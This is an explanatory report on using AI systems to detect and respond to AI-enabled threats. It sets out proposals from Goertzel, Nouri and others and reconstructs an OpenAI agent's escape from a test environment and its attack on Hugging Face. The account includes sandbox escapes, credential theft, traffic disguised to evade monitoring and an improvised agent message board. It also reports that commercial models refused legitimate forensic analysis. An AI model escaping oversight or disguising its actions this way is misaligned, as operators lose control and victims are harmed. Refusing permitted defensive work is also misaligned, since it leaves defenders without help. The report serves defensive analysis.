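# Using AI to watch for and respond to AI-enabled threats

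## What the proposal is and who has made it

A monitoring AI is an AI system that looks for threats, assesses them and may respond to them. Banks and email providers already use simple ones against card fraud and phishing. The proposal is to build far more capable ones that can act on threats from AI itself, such as automated hacking or AI systems escaping their operators' control, before damage occurs.

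The idea is at least fifteen years old. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, sketched a version that would cover the whole planet. Since then the proposal has moved from futurist essays into policy magazines and company announcements. In September 2026 researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving AI. Bomey and Sabin (2026), in *The solution to the AI safety crisis is more AI*, reported that industry executives and researchers saw more AI as the surest remedy. They wanted AI to help write the guardrails, secure computer systems, build safer training environments, and investigate and stop rogue agents. (An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line.)

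People who favour the idea mean very different things by it. The most modest version is a paragraph of text that anyone can paste into a chatbot, and the most sweeping is a machine with authority over the world. Every version delegates to an AI system some judgements or actions that would otherwise be left to people, and the versions differ mainly in how much they delegate.

### AI-enabled threats

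An AI-enabled threat is a serious danger that AI creates or enlarges, in some cases because people misuse it. *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that the country's cybersecurity agency has confirmed the first five attacks using AI agents, four of which breached Swiss organisations. Two of the four victims operate critical infrastructure, though the agency reported no major disruption.

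Other threats come from AI systems that act against the wishes of the people running them. Cameron (2026) reported in *OpenAI admits its agent went rogue, triggering a major hack* that an OpenAI agent broke out of a security test in July 2026 and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Observers regard this as the first real-world case of "loss of control", a scenario that had long worried researchers, according to Booth (2026) in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*. An AI system is called *misaligned* if it pursues aims its developers and users did not intend.

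Misuse differs from loss of control in that a person wanted the harm, and a victim often cannot tell which has happened. Booth notes that Hugging Face went to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, and nobody has yet identified the people behind the Swiss attacks. Inside the victim's network, a burst of fast automated activity may look much the same in either case, so much of the detection work is common to both. The remedies differ more, because a criminal will try to keep the attack going, whereas a company that has lost control of its agent will normally want to shut it down and help with the investigation, as OpenAI offered to do.

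Descriptions of the proposal call it "proactive" because the system would act before the harm occurs. Usually, investigators reconstruct what happened after a break-in, the victim closes the hole and the police look for a culprit. AI can help with this too. Hugging Face used a Chinese AI model to assess the attack after running into the guardrails of American ones, and companies have proposed what Bomey and Sabin liken to a flight recorder for agents, a record that investigators could study after an incident. A proactive system would step in while an intruder was still looking around, or would remove the weakness before any intruder came. How far ahead it would have to look depends on the version. A few seconds' warning may be enough for a power grid, while the most ambitious versions are meant to warn of technologies that nobody has invented yet.

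### One alert, four functions

A monitoring AI can do up to four things: detect threats, judge how serious they are, repair weaknesses in advance, and respond. An invented case shows how these work together. A regional water company with twelve pumping stations has given a monitoring AI access to its network.

The system starts with repair, before there is any sign of an attacker. In March it checks the software at all twelve stations and finds a known flaw in the program engineers use for remote access. It installs the fix at eleven stations. The twelfth has to wait for a maintenance shutdown in May, because installing the fix there would mean stopping the pumps.

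At ten past two on a Sunday morning in April, a contractor's account logs in to the twelfth station and opens more configuration files in four minutes than the contractor normally opens in a month. The account has permission to open all of them. In the detection step, the monitoring AI compares this activity with a year of records and raises an alert because the pace and the hour are both far out of line. The Hacker News reports that Italy's computer security incident response team describes the agent attacks it has observed in similar terms. Each action looks like normal traffic, and only the context reveals the attack, such as where requests come from, how often they arrive and in what order.

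Two important figures for this function are the *detection rate*, the share of real threats that a system flags, and the *base rate*, the share of all examined cases that are real threats. At a water company, the base rate is very low because nearly every login is an engineer doing their job.

Next the system makes a threat assessment, which is a judgement of how likely a harm is, how bad it would be and how soon it could come. The contractor may be dealing with an emergency, but the system finds no work order and puts the chance of a break-in at one in five. An intruder could alter the chemical dosing for 60,000 households within the hour. A second alert that night concerns an email to the accounts office. The email is almost certainly an attack, but at worst it could infect a single laptop. The system ranks the pumping station first, even though that threat is much less likely to be real.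 Security staff call this sorting by urgency *triage*.

The system could respond by messaging the duty engineer, suspending the contractor's account, or cutting the station off from the network and leaving the pumps running on their last safe settings. The company decides which of these it may do without approval. Suppose it may suspend accounts but needs a person's approval to disconnect a station. It suspends the account and wakes the engineer, who reads a four-line summary and approves the disconnection. If she does so without opening the logs, because the system is usually right, she is showing *automation bias*, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. On Monday the company brings the May shutdown forward, and the system installs the missing fix.

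### From a prompt to a digital immune system

Few versions of the proposal include all four functions. The smallest, the Canary Protocol, includes only judgement. It is a prompt, published in *What If We Used AI to Detect Threats to Humanity?*, that a reader can use to have a chatbot rate how real and serious the threat in a news story is. The chatbot has no access to anyone's network and cannot act, and the reader decides what to do with the rating.

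Some assistants go further and do part of a professional's work. Acklin, Topping and colleagues (2025), in *Pioneering Artificial Intelligence Integration Into Forensic Risk Assessment*, tested OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o on the Terrorist Radicalization Assessment Protocol–18, a structured checklist that trained assessors use to judge whether someone may be moving towards terrorist violence. They compared the accuracy and consistency of the model's coding with that of two trained people. The checklist covers people who may turn to violence with or without AI, but the same division of labour would apply to AI-enabled threats, with the model filling in the form and a professional taking responsibility for the conclusion. Cybersecurity firms also sell assistants, such as a Palo Alto Networks service that uses AI models to find security flaws and recommend fixes.

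Some newer products can respond to threats themselves instead of only recommending what the customer should do. In September 2026 Nvidia, the chipmaker, announced an open-source platform that monitors AI agents and can potentially quarantine them. More than 100 other companies took part, according to Bomey and Sabin. The platform is mainly meant to catch agents that misbehave while working for their own company, so it addresses loss of control more directly than misuse.

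The best-developed policy version addresses misuse and appeared in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, a magazine about man-made catastrophic risks. *To defend against malicious AI* (Nouri, 2025) calls on the United States to build a "digital immune system". Nouri says American policy has relied on keeping advanced chips away from rival countries and on developers' own safeguards against misuse. He wants to keep both and add a third pillar, "defensive AI", because neither stops a determined person who already has a capable open-source model.

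Nouri uses "defensive AI" to mean a set of specialised models. Developers would train each model on large amounts of normal activity from the system it will protect, along with known patterns of attack such as phishing emails or malicious DNA designs. The model would then flag departures from normal activity and act to contain them, if necessary before anyone has noticed a problem. He cites bank fraud filters, which flag suspect transactions within milliseconds, as evidence that the method works.

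Nouri's three main applications are mostly still to come. On the power grid, a model trained on readings from healthy equipment would flag hidden code running at a substation, or odd voltage flows, before anything broke. In laboratories that make DNA to order, a model would compare every requested sequence with a constantly updated database of pathogen fragments and halt production if it found toxin genes or unusual combinations. On social media, models would pick out synthetic images and coordinated bot accounts before their material spread. Nouri concedes that detection tools for social media were not keeping up when he wrote.

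Nouri's example of using AI to repair weaknesses is the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems found and patched software flaws automatically. He wants the US government to fund similar work in other fields and to form a coalition of standards bodies, security agencies and industry groups that would test defensive tools before organisations relied on them. Small utilities, school systems and local governments would get help installing the tools, and the people who operate the threatened systems would have a say in the design. Because the tools would sit deep inside critical infrastructure and take in sensitive data, Nouri says they would need privacy protections and the same hostile testing and supply-chain checks as any other national-security asset. He does not specify which actions, if any, should require a person's approval.

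### A worldwide guardian

Nouri's models would each guard one network or laboratory, while Goertzel, an AI researcher who had founded two computer science firms, wanted to know what it would take to guard everything. He started from the Singularity, the point at which machines much more intelligent than people would begin to transform the world in ways nobody can predict. He expected technology to let small groups do more and more damage with less and less money and skill, and he thought nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly. As a stopgap he suggested an AI Nanny, a "mildly superhuman" AI to "protect us from ourselves and our technology" while people worked on the harder problem.

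The "mildly" superhuman Nanny would be perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes. It would be connected to powerful surveillance systems worldwide, both online and in physical space, and would control a massive contingent of robots, with links to building automation, robot factories and self-driving cars. One of its preprogrammed goals would be to help abolish disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods. Another, which would make it a guardian, would be to prevent the development of any technology that threatened its ability to pursue the rest. That goal is worded broadly, since it treats a technology as dangerous if it interferes with the Nanny's work.

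The limits on this power would also take the form of goals. The Nanny would have strong inhibitions against altering its own goals, rapidly changing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew about it beforehand. It would have to stay open to suggestions from thoughtful people that it was misreading its instructions. Within 200 years, a figure that Goertzel admits is somewhat arbitrary, it would have to hand control of the world to a more intelligent AI rather than to a human government.

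All of these safeguards are inside the machine. Goertzel's only answer to the objection that somebody might notice a fatal flaw just after the launch, when it was too late to undo, was "Oops." In his account, either one party would install the Nanny without asking anyone, or the most powerful governments would have to cooperate more closely than they did in 2011. He thought an open, international and democratic project would make it less likely that the builders gave themselves a secret override. He did not much like the idea of a Nanny, and compared it to government, which he also found odious but necessary. He presented the essay as a "call to brains" rather than a call to start building.

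*Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity* (2012), a later journal paper, widened the Nanny's purpose. The Nanny might delay the Singularity until people understood how to bring it about well, or might prevent it forever. The earlier essay had considered it undesirable to hold back new technology permanently or for a very long time. Later writers wanted something easier to control than a superhuman machine, and suggested worldwide "AI police" that would run on narrow AI, meaning systems built for particular tasks.

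A writer in the effective altruism movement proposed a "guardian AI" in 2024. The idea builds on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, which holds that some level of technology will almost certainly destroy civilisation unless people take unprecedented precautions. On this view, every such risk must be eliminated in advance because nobody can learn from a mistake that ends civilisation, and no human organisation could manage that.

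The guardian would therefore be fully superintelligent. It would forecast dangerous technologies, develop defences against them in advance, watch the world in real time and eliminate any risks it found. It would have authority in every country and some freedom to act on its own, and it might also steer particular people towards safer behaviour. The proposal also includes "intelligence restriction", a permanent ceiling on the intelligence of all other AI systems and all living beings, including humans, to keep the guardian stronger than any rival. The ceiling would supposedly be so high that nobody would suffer from it.

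The scheme has two conditions, which researchers and states would probably need to meet by 2030. Researchers must first solve the alignment problem, which means making an AI that is more capable than people follow human values and intentions. Otherwise, people could permanently lose control of a guardian with this much authority. States must also set up an international institution to appoint and instruct the guardian. The institution would need authority above national law but would not have to be a world government. The guardian's task has no end, whereas Goertzel's Nanny has a retirement date.

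## The argument that people cannot keep up

Goertzel's Nanny would watch the whole planet and Nouri's models would each watch one network or laboratory, but the reasoning behind them is much the same. It has three premises and a conclusion:

1. AI-enabled threats are too many, too fast and too unfamiliar for people to follow.
2. AI systems can follow them.
3. Slowing the threats at their source will not be enough.
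4. Therefore AI systems should do the watching.

The first premise combines three claims that need different evidence. For example, a company might face few threats and still react too slowly to all of them.

### Too many

The best-known figure comes from Mills (2026), who reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. An incident is any case in which a model took a step that outside evaluators would consider problematic, such as escaping a sandbox (a secure test environment), hijacking a website or trying to get round a monitor. Failed attempts count too. Some incidents come from tests in which the companies were deliberately provoking bad behaviour, and most have caused no known real-world harm.

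The number of incidents also depends on how much testing the companies do. Anthropic reported that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of runs in one set of tests, which it could not solve without escaping. At that rate, a million runs would produce 15,000 escape attempts. Mills's sources said companies carry out hundreds of thousands of runs, or more.

Ten days before Mills's report, OpenAI had disclosed only six new incidents (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). Both numbers can be right, because the industry has no agreed definition of an incident. A narrow definition would cover only events that caused harm or could have. The EU code of practice that OpenAI signed sets reporting deadlines for security breaches and serious harm, but a German wiki full of OpenAI's agents fit neither category well. After that episode, the company said it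 was "past time" to define reporting standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*.

Somebody has to look through the incidents to find the harmful ones, even if most are harmless. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company's review had "not been as fast as we would have liked". The count is therefore good evidence that the companies have a backlog, but much weaker evidence of how dangerous their models are.

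Better test environments might have prevented part of that backlog. Experts quoted in Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking* (2026) traced the summer's break-ins by OpenAI and Anthropic models to preventable weaknesses in the test environments that people had built. The companies had deliberately relaxed the models' safeguards, and the models attacked real systems while trying to complete the tests. Fixing the environments would reduce incidents without any monitoring AI, although some of the executives and researchers who spoke to Mills doubted that companies could prevent all problematic behaviour.

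### Too fast

The evidence on speed is stronger. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese state-sponsored hackers had used its Claude model to spy on about thirty targets. Nguyen writes in *Scaling Intelligence* that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Jen Easterly, who led the US cybersecurity agency CISA from 2021 to 2025, describes the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in Oman Observer's *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* (2026). She writes that the agents carried out more than 17,000 actions before Hugging Face contained them, and that OpenAI took several days to realise the agents were its own.

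A few weeks before that attack, on 22 June, the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, had issued a joint warning. In NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026), the agencies' leaders wrote that the most advanced AI models would transform both attack and defence, and that "the timeline is not years, it is months." They explained that AI shortens the time between the discovery of a flaw and its first use in an attack, which makes every delay in patching more dangerous. CyberScoop's *Five Eyes alliance say advanced AI hacking models months away* notes that the statement cites no classified sources, so outsiders have to take the forecast largely on the agencies' authority.

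Leaders of the companies that build the models made a similar forecast two months later. OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, an open letter dated 27 August, warned that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread and sophisticated "in the coming months". Its more than 100 signatories included the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, according to CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"*. They wrote that defenders had a "limited window" to use AI to fix weaknesses that had built up over years. They asked every organisation to treat the work as urgently as a major incident, governments to pay for defence at essential services that lacked the staff or budget to act, and AI companies to give defenders access to models, funding and hands-on help.

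Some of the signatories sell the models that they want hospitals and water companies to use, which is a reason to be careful about their proposed solution. It is a weaker reason to doubt their account of the problem, because government agencies that sell no models had already reached the same conclusion in June.

Those agencies also wanted defenders to use AI, for example to find flaws earlier and monitor unusual behaviour. But they wrote that success would come from "getting the basics right", and most of their advice would have been sensible ten years ago: disconnect what does not need to be online, replace unsupported systems, limit who has access and rehearse for a breach.

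Faster detection does not shorten a delay in a later step, such as the one at the invented water company's twelfth pumping station. In October 2026 AI uncovered serious flaws, some of them decades old, in PHP, software that millions of websites use. Governments and companies shut down sites to patch them. In a letter of 17 November published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2026), Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds cited the case and warned that testing and installing patches across connected systems can take weeks or months. By then the flaw is public knowledge. The senators therefore asked for AI tools that develop and test fixes as well as tools that detect attacks.

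### Too unfamiliar

People who write rules for a powerful model have to imagine everything it might do to reach its goal. An AI executive quoted by Bomey and Sabin compared this to keeping a teenager at home at night. A parent can forbid leaving through the doors, the garage or the windows, but would hardly think to forbid building a bulldozer and driving it through the wall.

The best recent evidence on foresight comes from forecasts of AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. The general public and superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were the most accurate, though they overestimated progress. What they promised within six months generally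 took six to 18 months. *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, also did well, with events moving at 70 to 90% of the pace it described.

Some of the misses were large. Todd expected faster AI progress than most forecasters did, but he predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. It scored 94% by September. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

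Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers a survey whose median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, against an actual 40.7%. The median forecasts for software engineering and simple computer tasks were also fairly close. But the forecasters were 20 percentage points too low on Cybench, which tests hacking skill and is the most relevant of these benchmarks for planning a defence against automated hacking.

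Todd's results support the claim about unfamiliarity only in part. The forecasts covered things like test scores and revenue, and nobody had to name the next kind of attack. Todd also scored only people, so his results don't show whether an AI forecaster would have done better. People can also improve. Todd explains that his early forecasts were too slow largely because he only half believed that the faster trend since 2024 would last, and they became more accurate once he corrected this. The results do suggest that governments should consult the people who run the AI companies, who have been the best guides to what is coming, though they also have the most money at stake in what others believe.

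### What AI can follow

AI systems can read far more than people can, and they can do it around the clock. For premise 2 to hold, they must also be able to tell threats from ordinary activity, and reading more does not always help with that. The senators' letter mentions major US banks that have found unauthorised AI agents in customers' accounts. In some cases the banks cannot tell whether the customer sent the agent or whether it is rogue. A monitoring AI would see the same clicks, so it would need information from outside the account about whom the agent works for. This is presumably why the signatories of the OpenAI letter want agents to have traceable identities.

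AI may be more useful against the bulldozer problem. According to Bomey and Sabin, companies increasingly use AI to automate red teaming, the practice of attacking one's own systems to find their weaknesses. A model that tries thousands of escapes might find a route that no person would have thought to block, but a model trained only on past attacks may miss new routes just as people do.

Having the tools also doesn't ensure that security teams will use them. Bomey and Sabin say some teams already feel overwhelmed by the changing threats and the choice of products.

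### Slowing the threats at their source

CyberScoop reports that the Five Eyes agencies expect advanced hacking abilities to become broadly available within the year, even though AI companies are restricting access to the models that have them. If the agencies are right, governments and companies can't keep dangerous capabilities out of the wrong hands for long, and there will be more threats to watch for.

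One reason is that models can be copied. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and CISA warned that Chinese companies were running industrial-scale campaigns to distil American frontier models. Distilling a model means training another one on its answers, which can transfer much of its ability at a fraction of the cost. Even if a company refuses to release its best model, others can still copy part of what makes it valuable or dangerous.

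This is good evidence about misuse, where one determined attacker with a single copy of a capable model may be enough to cause harm, but it is weaker evidence about loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face included an unreleased model in OpenAI's own tests, which OpenAI could stop at any time. In September, Mills reported, OpenAI paused training on its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. As long as only a few companies have the most capable systems, slowing development at those companies directly addresses the threat. Premise 3 is therefore a better argument for using AI to guard power grids and hospitals than for using it to guard other AI inside a laboratory.

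### Two arguments about timing

A subtler case for AI defence starts from AI speeding up AI research. One writer on the alignment problem calls this a race between two feedback loops. In the capability loop, AI systems do some of the research that makes AI more capable, and the improved systems then do more and better research. In the safety loop, people improve safety with AI systems they can already trust, which might help with alignment research, harden computer networks, or watch for rogue agents. Better protection lets people safely use a more capable generation of AI, which improves safety further.

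Suppose a company releases one new model a year and its safety team needs six months to evaluate each, which leaves the team time to spare. If AI then makes the research three times as fast but evaluation still depends entirely on people, the company releases three models a year and the team can evaluate only two, so the backlog grows by one model every year. To keep up, the company must either speed up the evaluations with AI or release fewer models, which the argument describes as the safety loop outpacing the capability loop or restraining it.

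The argument shows why it is risky to leave protection to people while AI speeds up everything else, but it does not show that AI can do the safety work. Some researchers think AI help will be useless or unsafe until people have made radical progress on alignment themselves. This objection matters most when deciding whether to trust a monitoring AI.

The second argument concerns the order in which abilities arrive. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, Forethought, 2025) argues that when AI is improving quickly, even a small speed-up can matter a great deal if it makes a protective ability arrive before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. For example, if AI that can help an amateur make a pandemic virus were to arrive in March, and AI that can reliably screen DNA orders for such viruses in June, the world would be exposed for three months. Bringing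 the screening forward by four months would make it ready in February.

Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt suggest several ways to speed up protective AI tools, such as collecting the specialised data a tool will need, building tests that developers can use as targets, and persuading AI companies to devote computing power to the tool. Markets will speed up profitable applications anyway, so extra effort may bring those forward by only weeks or months, but it may bring forward tools that few people would pay for by years. They also point out that a group can usually speed up a helpful tool on its own, whereas delaying a harmful one more often requires others to agree.

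Their list includes both pathogen monitoring and forecasting tools. They hope that AI with a strong forecasting record could give people earlier notice of new technologies, and that rival parties might trust the same forecasts. Todd's findings suggest there is plenty of room for improvement.

But a tool protects nobody until people install it. In the example, screening that is ready in February comes too late if DNA companies take six months to adopt it. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt include barriers to adoption among the things to work on. But the senators say patches can already take weeks or months to install, and delays like that could easily cancel the whole gain from earlier invention. The speed-up may also help attackers, since they too can use an AI that finds software flaws.

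### Warnings that nobody acts on

Institutions often receive warnings and do not act on them. If this is the usual cause of failure, a system that produces more warnings does not address the main problem.

In her Oman Observer op-ed, Easterly supports the argument with past disasters that were preceded by warnings. In the summer before the attacks of 11 September 2001, a memo from Phoenix flagged an unusual number of people of interest at Arizona flight schools. Officials had intelligence that two known al-Qaeda operatives had entered the country, and classified reports pointed to an imminent plot. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers at a NASA contractor warned that cold weather could damage its O-ring seals. Evidence of bad mortgages was building up openly before the financial crisis of 2008. Several analyses had predicted that a large tsunami could overwhelm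 the defences of the Fukushima nuclear plant, as one did in 2011.

The examples show more than one kind of failure. In 2001 the clues still had to be put together, and software that connected them might have helped. The Challenger engineers had already understood the danger and reported it, so a better detector would have added little. All four cases are also disasters chosen in hindsight. Judging how often institutions are wrong to ignore a warning requires counting the ignored warnings that came to nothing as well, which Easterly does not do. She does accept that not every warning deserves drastic action.

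People have clearly failed to detect some recent AI incidents promptly. Anthropic found that its models had broken into three organisations during testing, and two of those organisations had not noticed (PBS, *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing*). OpenAI rated two of its own incidents "critical" but did not discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). A monitoring AI that caught such activity within minutes would be useful.

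AI monitoring would have helped less with the German wiki incident. The Next Web cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's leaders had known about it for weeks and said nothing. The think tank CNAS (2026), which called the Hugging Face breach a warning shot, worried that policymakers and the public may be seeing only "the tip of the iceberg". It wanted information to flow more freely and the government to become better at evaluating risks. Alerts are of little use to an agency without staff who can judge them. Federal News Network's October commentary, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), argues that the US government is losing the expertise it needs and must start rebuilding it now.

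Easterly's own remedy is a council of people. Every week, the federal government would bring together technical leaders from the main American AI companies and its top intelligence and security officials. They would review incidents, near misses and newly discovered capabilities, including those of openly available and foreign models. They would then ask what the most dangerous plausible explanation was, and what to do now if it were true. Each meeting would produce a classified assessment of the most likely scenarios, the evidence for and against them, the gaps in knowledge and the steps to take.

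The assessment would go to one senior White House official, who would be accountable for what happened next and could order tests, convene an emergency response or take the matter to the president. Easterly thinks this would need no new agency or law. She points to a forum that CISA set up when she led it, in which competing companies shared sensitive threat information with the government. She thinks the forum lacked "cadence and consequence", which the weekly meeting and the named official are meant to supply.

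By November the White House had a Task Force for Super Intelligence, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell, Rounds Urge White House to Build Strong, Coordinated Approach*. Senators Cantwell and Rounds wrote to Clayton and asked the task force to convene many of the same people. They proposed that it first secure existing systems, partly with defensive AI, whereas Easterly wants a body that decides what the warnings mean.

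AI could help Easterly's council detect threats by sorting the week's incidents and finding connections between them. It could also ease a staff shortage by writing and testing patches. But it cannot make an official accept the consequences of acting on a warning that may turn out to be false. Many extra alerts might even make officials more likely to discount them.

People need less resolve in the moment if they have decided beforehand what to do. Panjabi (2026) argues in *I served as the White House's top biosecurity official* that protection against AI-assisted biological threats requires clear triggers for action, set before a crisis. A monitoring AI with permission to respond is such a trigger. The invented water company decided in advance when it allowed the system to suspend accounts, so nobody needed the resolve to do it at ten past two on a Sunday morning. But the managers needed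 some resolve to grant that permission, and they will need it again the first time the system locks out an honest contractor during an emergency repair.

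## How a monitoring AI detects a threat

The water company's system could act at ten past two on a Sunday morning only because it had a year of login records to compare with that night's. Detection usually takes five steps: the system collects records like these, filters out the harmless ones, connects the remaining weak signals, raises an alert and investigates. Security teams have long used fixed rules for much of this work, such as flagging any account with ten failed logins in a minute. AI adds the most to the investigation step and the least to collection.

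### From records to an alert

A company has to decide in advance what to record, because it can't recover events that its systems never logged. Companies usually record logins, opened files, started programs and traffic between machines. A fixed rule can count failed logins but can do little with text, which a language model can read. Monitoring with AI therefore makes it worth also keeping emails and a model's *chain of thought*, the text in which many AI models work through a problem before they act.

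Nearly all of these records are harmless, so the next step is to filter them. Fixed rules run quickly and need little computing power, and an engineer can see exactly why one fired. The security company Elastic reviewed each stage of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face and concluded that its existing rules already covered those types of behaviour, such as harvesting passwords and moving from one group of servers to another. Elastic sells the rules and matched them to the attack afterwards, which is easier than catching it live. Still, the review suggests that an attack by AI agents can look quite ordinary in the records.

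A rule covers only what its author thought of. Statistical models, like those in Nouri's "defensive AI", can catch what the author missed because they flag any departure from normal activity. A language model can also consider context. It could, for instance, read the maintenance schedule and see that an engineer had announced the night's work a week earlier. Running a large model on every record would be slow and expensive, so the rules often run first. In a system that Elastic built from its own products, fixed queries close the obvious false alarms without using a model, and AI agents investigate the rest.

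Many attacks produce no single suspicious record, so the system has to connect weak signals. Suppose that at the water company one harmless login in 50 comes at an odd hour, one in 100 opens an unusual number of files, and one in ten has no matching work order. If these were independent, all three would coincide in only one harmless login in 50,000, and the combination would be well worth an alert. But an engineer called out to a burst pipe at night will log in late, open many files and have no work order, so far more than one harmless login in 50,000 will show all three.

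A fixed rule can combine these three signals if someone has written it to do so. A language model can also search the call-out log or the engineer's messages for evidence of the burst pipe, and it can link signals that nobody had thought to link. It can also link unrelated signals, so someone still has to check its explanation.

When the system detects a possible threat, it raises an alert and assigns it a severity level. The level usually determines whether someone is called immediately, even at night, or the alert waits in a queue until working hours. Lowering the threshold for calling someone catches more attacks, but real attacks are so rare that most of the calls will be false alarms. AI can help by writing a short explanation of each alert, so that the person who answers the phone does not have to start from a list of codes.

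Investigation is the slowest step for people, who have to gather everything the suspicious account did, find out which machines it reached and decide whether the activity was an attack. Elastic, which sells AI agents for this work, reports that they finish in under three minutes an investigation that used to take a person 30. The figure doesn't measure how often the agents reach the right verdict.

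### The weekend at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face shows all five steps. The attackers were the AI agents that had left a test environment at OpenAI, but at the time Hugging Face had only its own security records as evidence.

The company was already using a language model to separate real signals in those records from the daily noise. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), this AI triage first revealed the attack by connecting several signals. This is one of the first cases of a monitoring AI finding an AI intruder that a victim has described in detail.

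But the software did not detect the intrusion quickly. The agents first ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers on Saturday 11 July. That was also their busiest day, with 7,677 recorded actions, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026). By that night they had used a single stolen credential to gain administrator rights over several of the company's clusters (groups of servers managed together). The agents had been inside for almost two days when they took their last recorded action on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut off network access.

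Hugging Face's later timeline, which noze summarises, explains part of the delay. Several layers of the company's defences produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not rated as severe as they should have been, and nobody saw the whole picture while the agents were still at work. The signals were probably connected late, which would reconcile this account with the earlier statement that connecting them exposed the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a severe signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which also suggests that the alert step was the weak one.

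### Reconstructing 17,600 actions

After stopping the attack, Hugging Face had to find out what the agents had touched. During the response, its staff retrieved some of the agents' logs from an outside server that the agents had used as a base. They matched these logs with the platform's records and recovered about 17,600 actions, which they grouped into about 6,280 clusters of related activity, according to the summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). The total includes thousands of actions from before the agents reached Hugging Face and excludes any that the investigators could not recover.

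A person who spent one minute on each action in the log would need 293 hours, or more than seven working weeks, and most of that time would go to actions that failed. Hugging Face instead gave the log to AI agents, which rebuilt the order of events, listed the passwords and keys involved, and separated real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days.

AI also helped the investigators read the logs they already had. The agents had disguised much of their traffic by splitting it up and encrypting it. noze reports that a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and that investigators found the rest after reproducing the encryption key. Any secret they missed could have been a password that still worked, and nobody would have known to change it.

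The finished reconstruction showed Hugging Face that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected with the hacking tests the agents were trying to solve. Network traffic records also ruled out bulk copying from an internal database that the agents had read. OpenAI later did its own investigation and found that its agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

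### Why the first models refused

Hugging Face's investigators first used leading commercial models over the internet. The analysis required sending these models large volumes of real attack commands, and the providers' safety filters blocked the requests. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused a large part of the work.

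The refusals happened because a filter with access only to the request cannot check who is asking or why. An investigator who wants to know what a piece of attack code does may send a model exactly the same code as a criminal who wants to use it. The investigators could have told the model that they were responding to a break-in, but a criminal could make the same claim.

Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an *open-weight* model (one that anyone can download and run) built by the Chinese company Z.ai. It ran the model on its own servers, so no outside provider could block a request and the stolen credentials in the logs never left the company. Hugging Face advised defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an emergency, but it did not conclude that commercial models should drop their safeguards.

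Other defenders have had the same trouble. In SC Media's *Hugging Face uses GLM 5.2 to investigate AI agent-driven cyberattack*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs said he still used Opus 4.6, an older Anthropic model, because newer ones increasingly blocked legitimate analysis. OpenAI and Anthropic run programmes that give defenders their strongest security models, but only organisations the companies approve can join.

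### What OpenAI noticed, and when

OpenAI had earlier and better warning than its victim. OpenAI's technical report and a shorter account, OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), give this sequence:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI saw | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July alert did not know about the board or see its significance |
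| 27 June | A monitoring tool flagged agents scanning the internal network | On-call staff traced this to a hacking test and advised that it could continue |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of a shared software service, and responders found that somebody had gained administrator control of it | OpenAI took the service offline, fixed it and resumed the tests on 7 July |
| 17 July | Staff had learned of Hugging Face's public disclosure | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
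| 19 July | An alert flagged unusual use of internal credentials | OpenAI began stopping the tests and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

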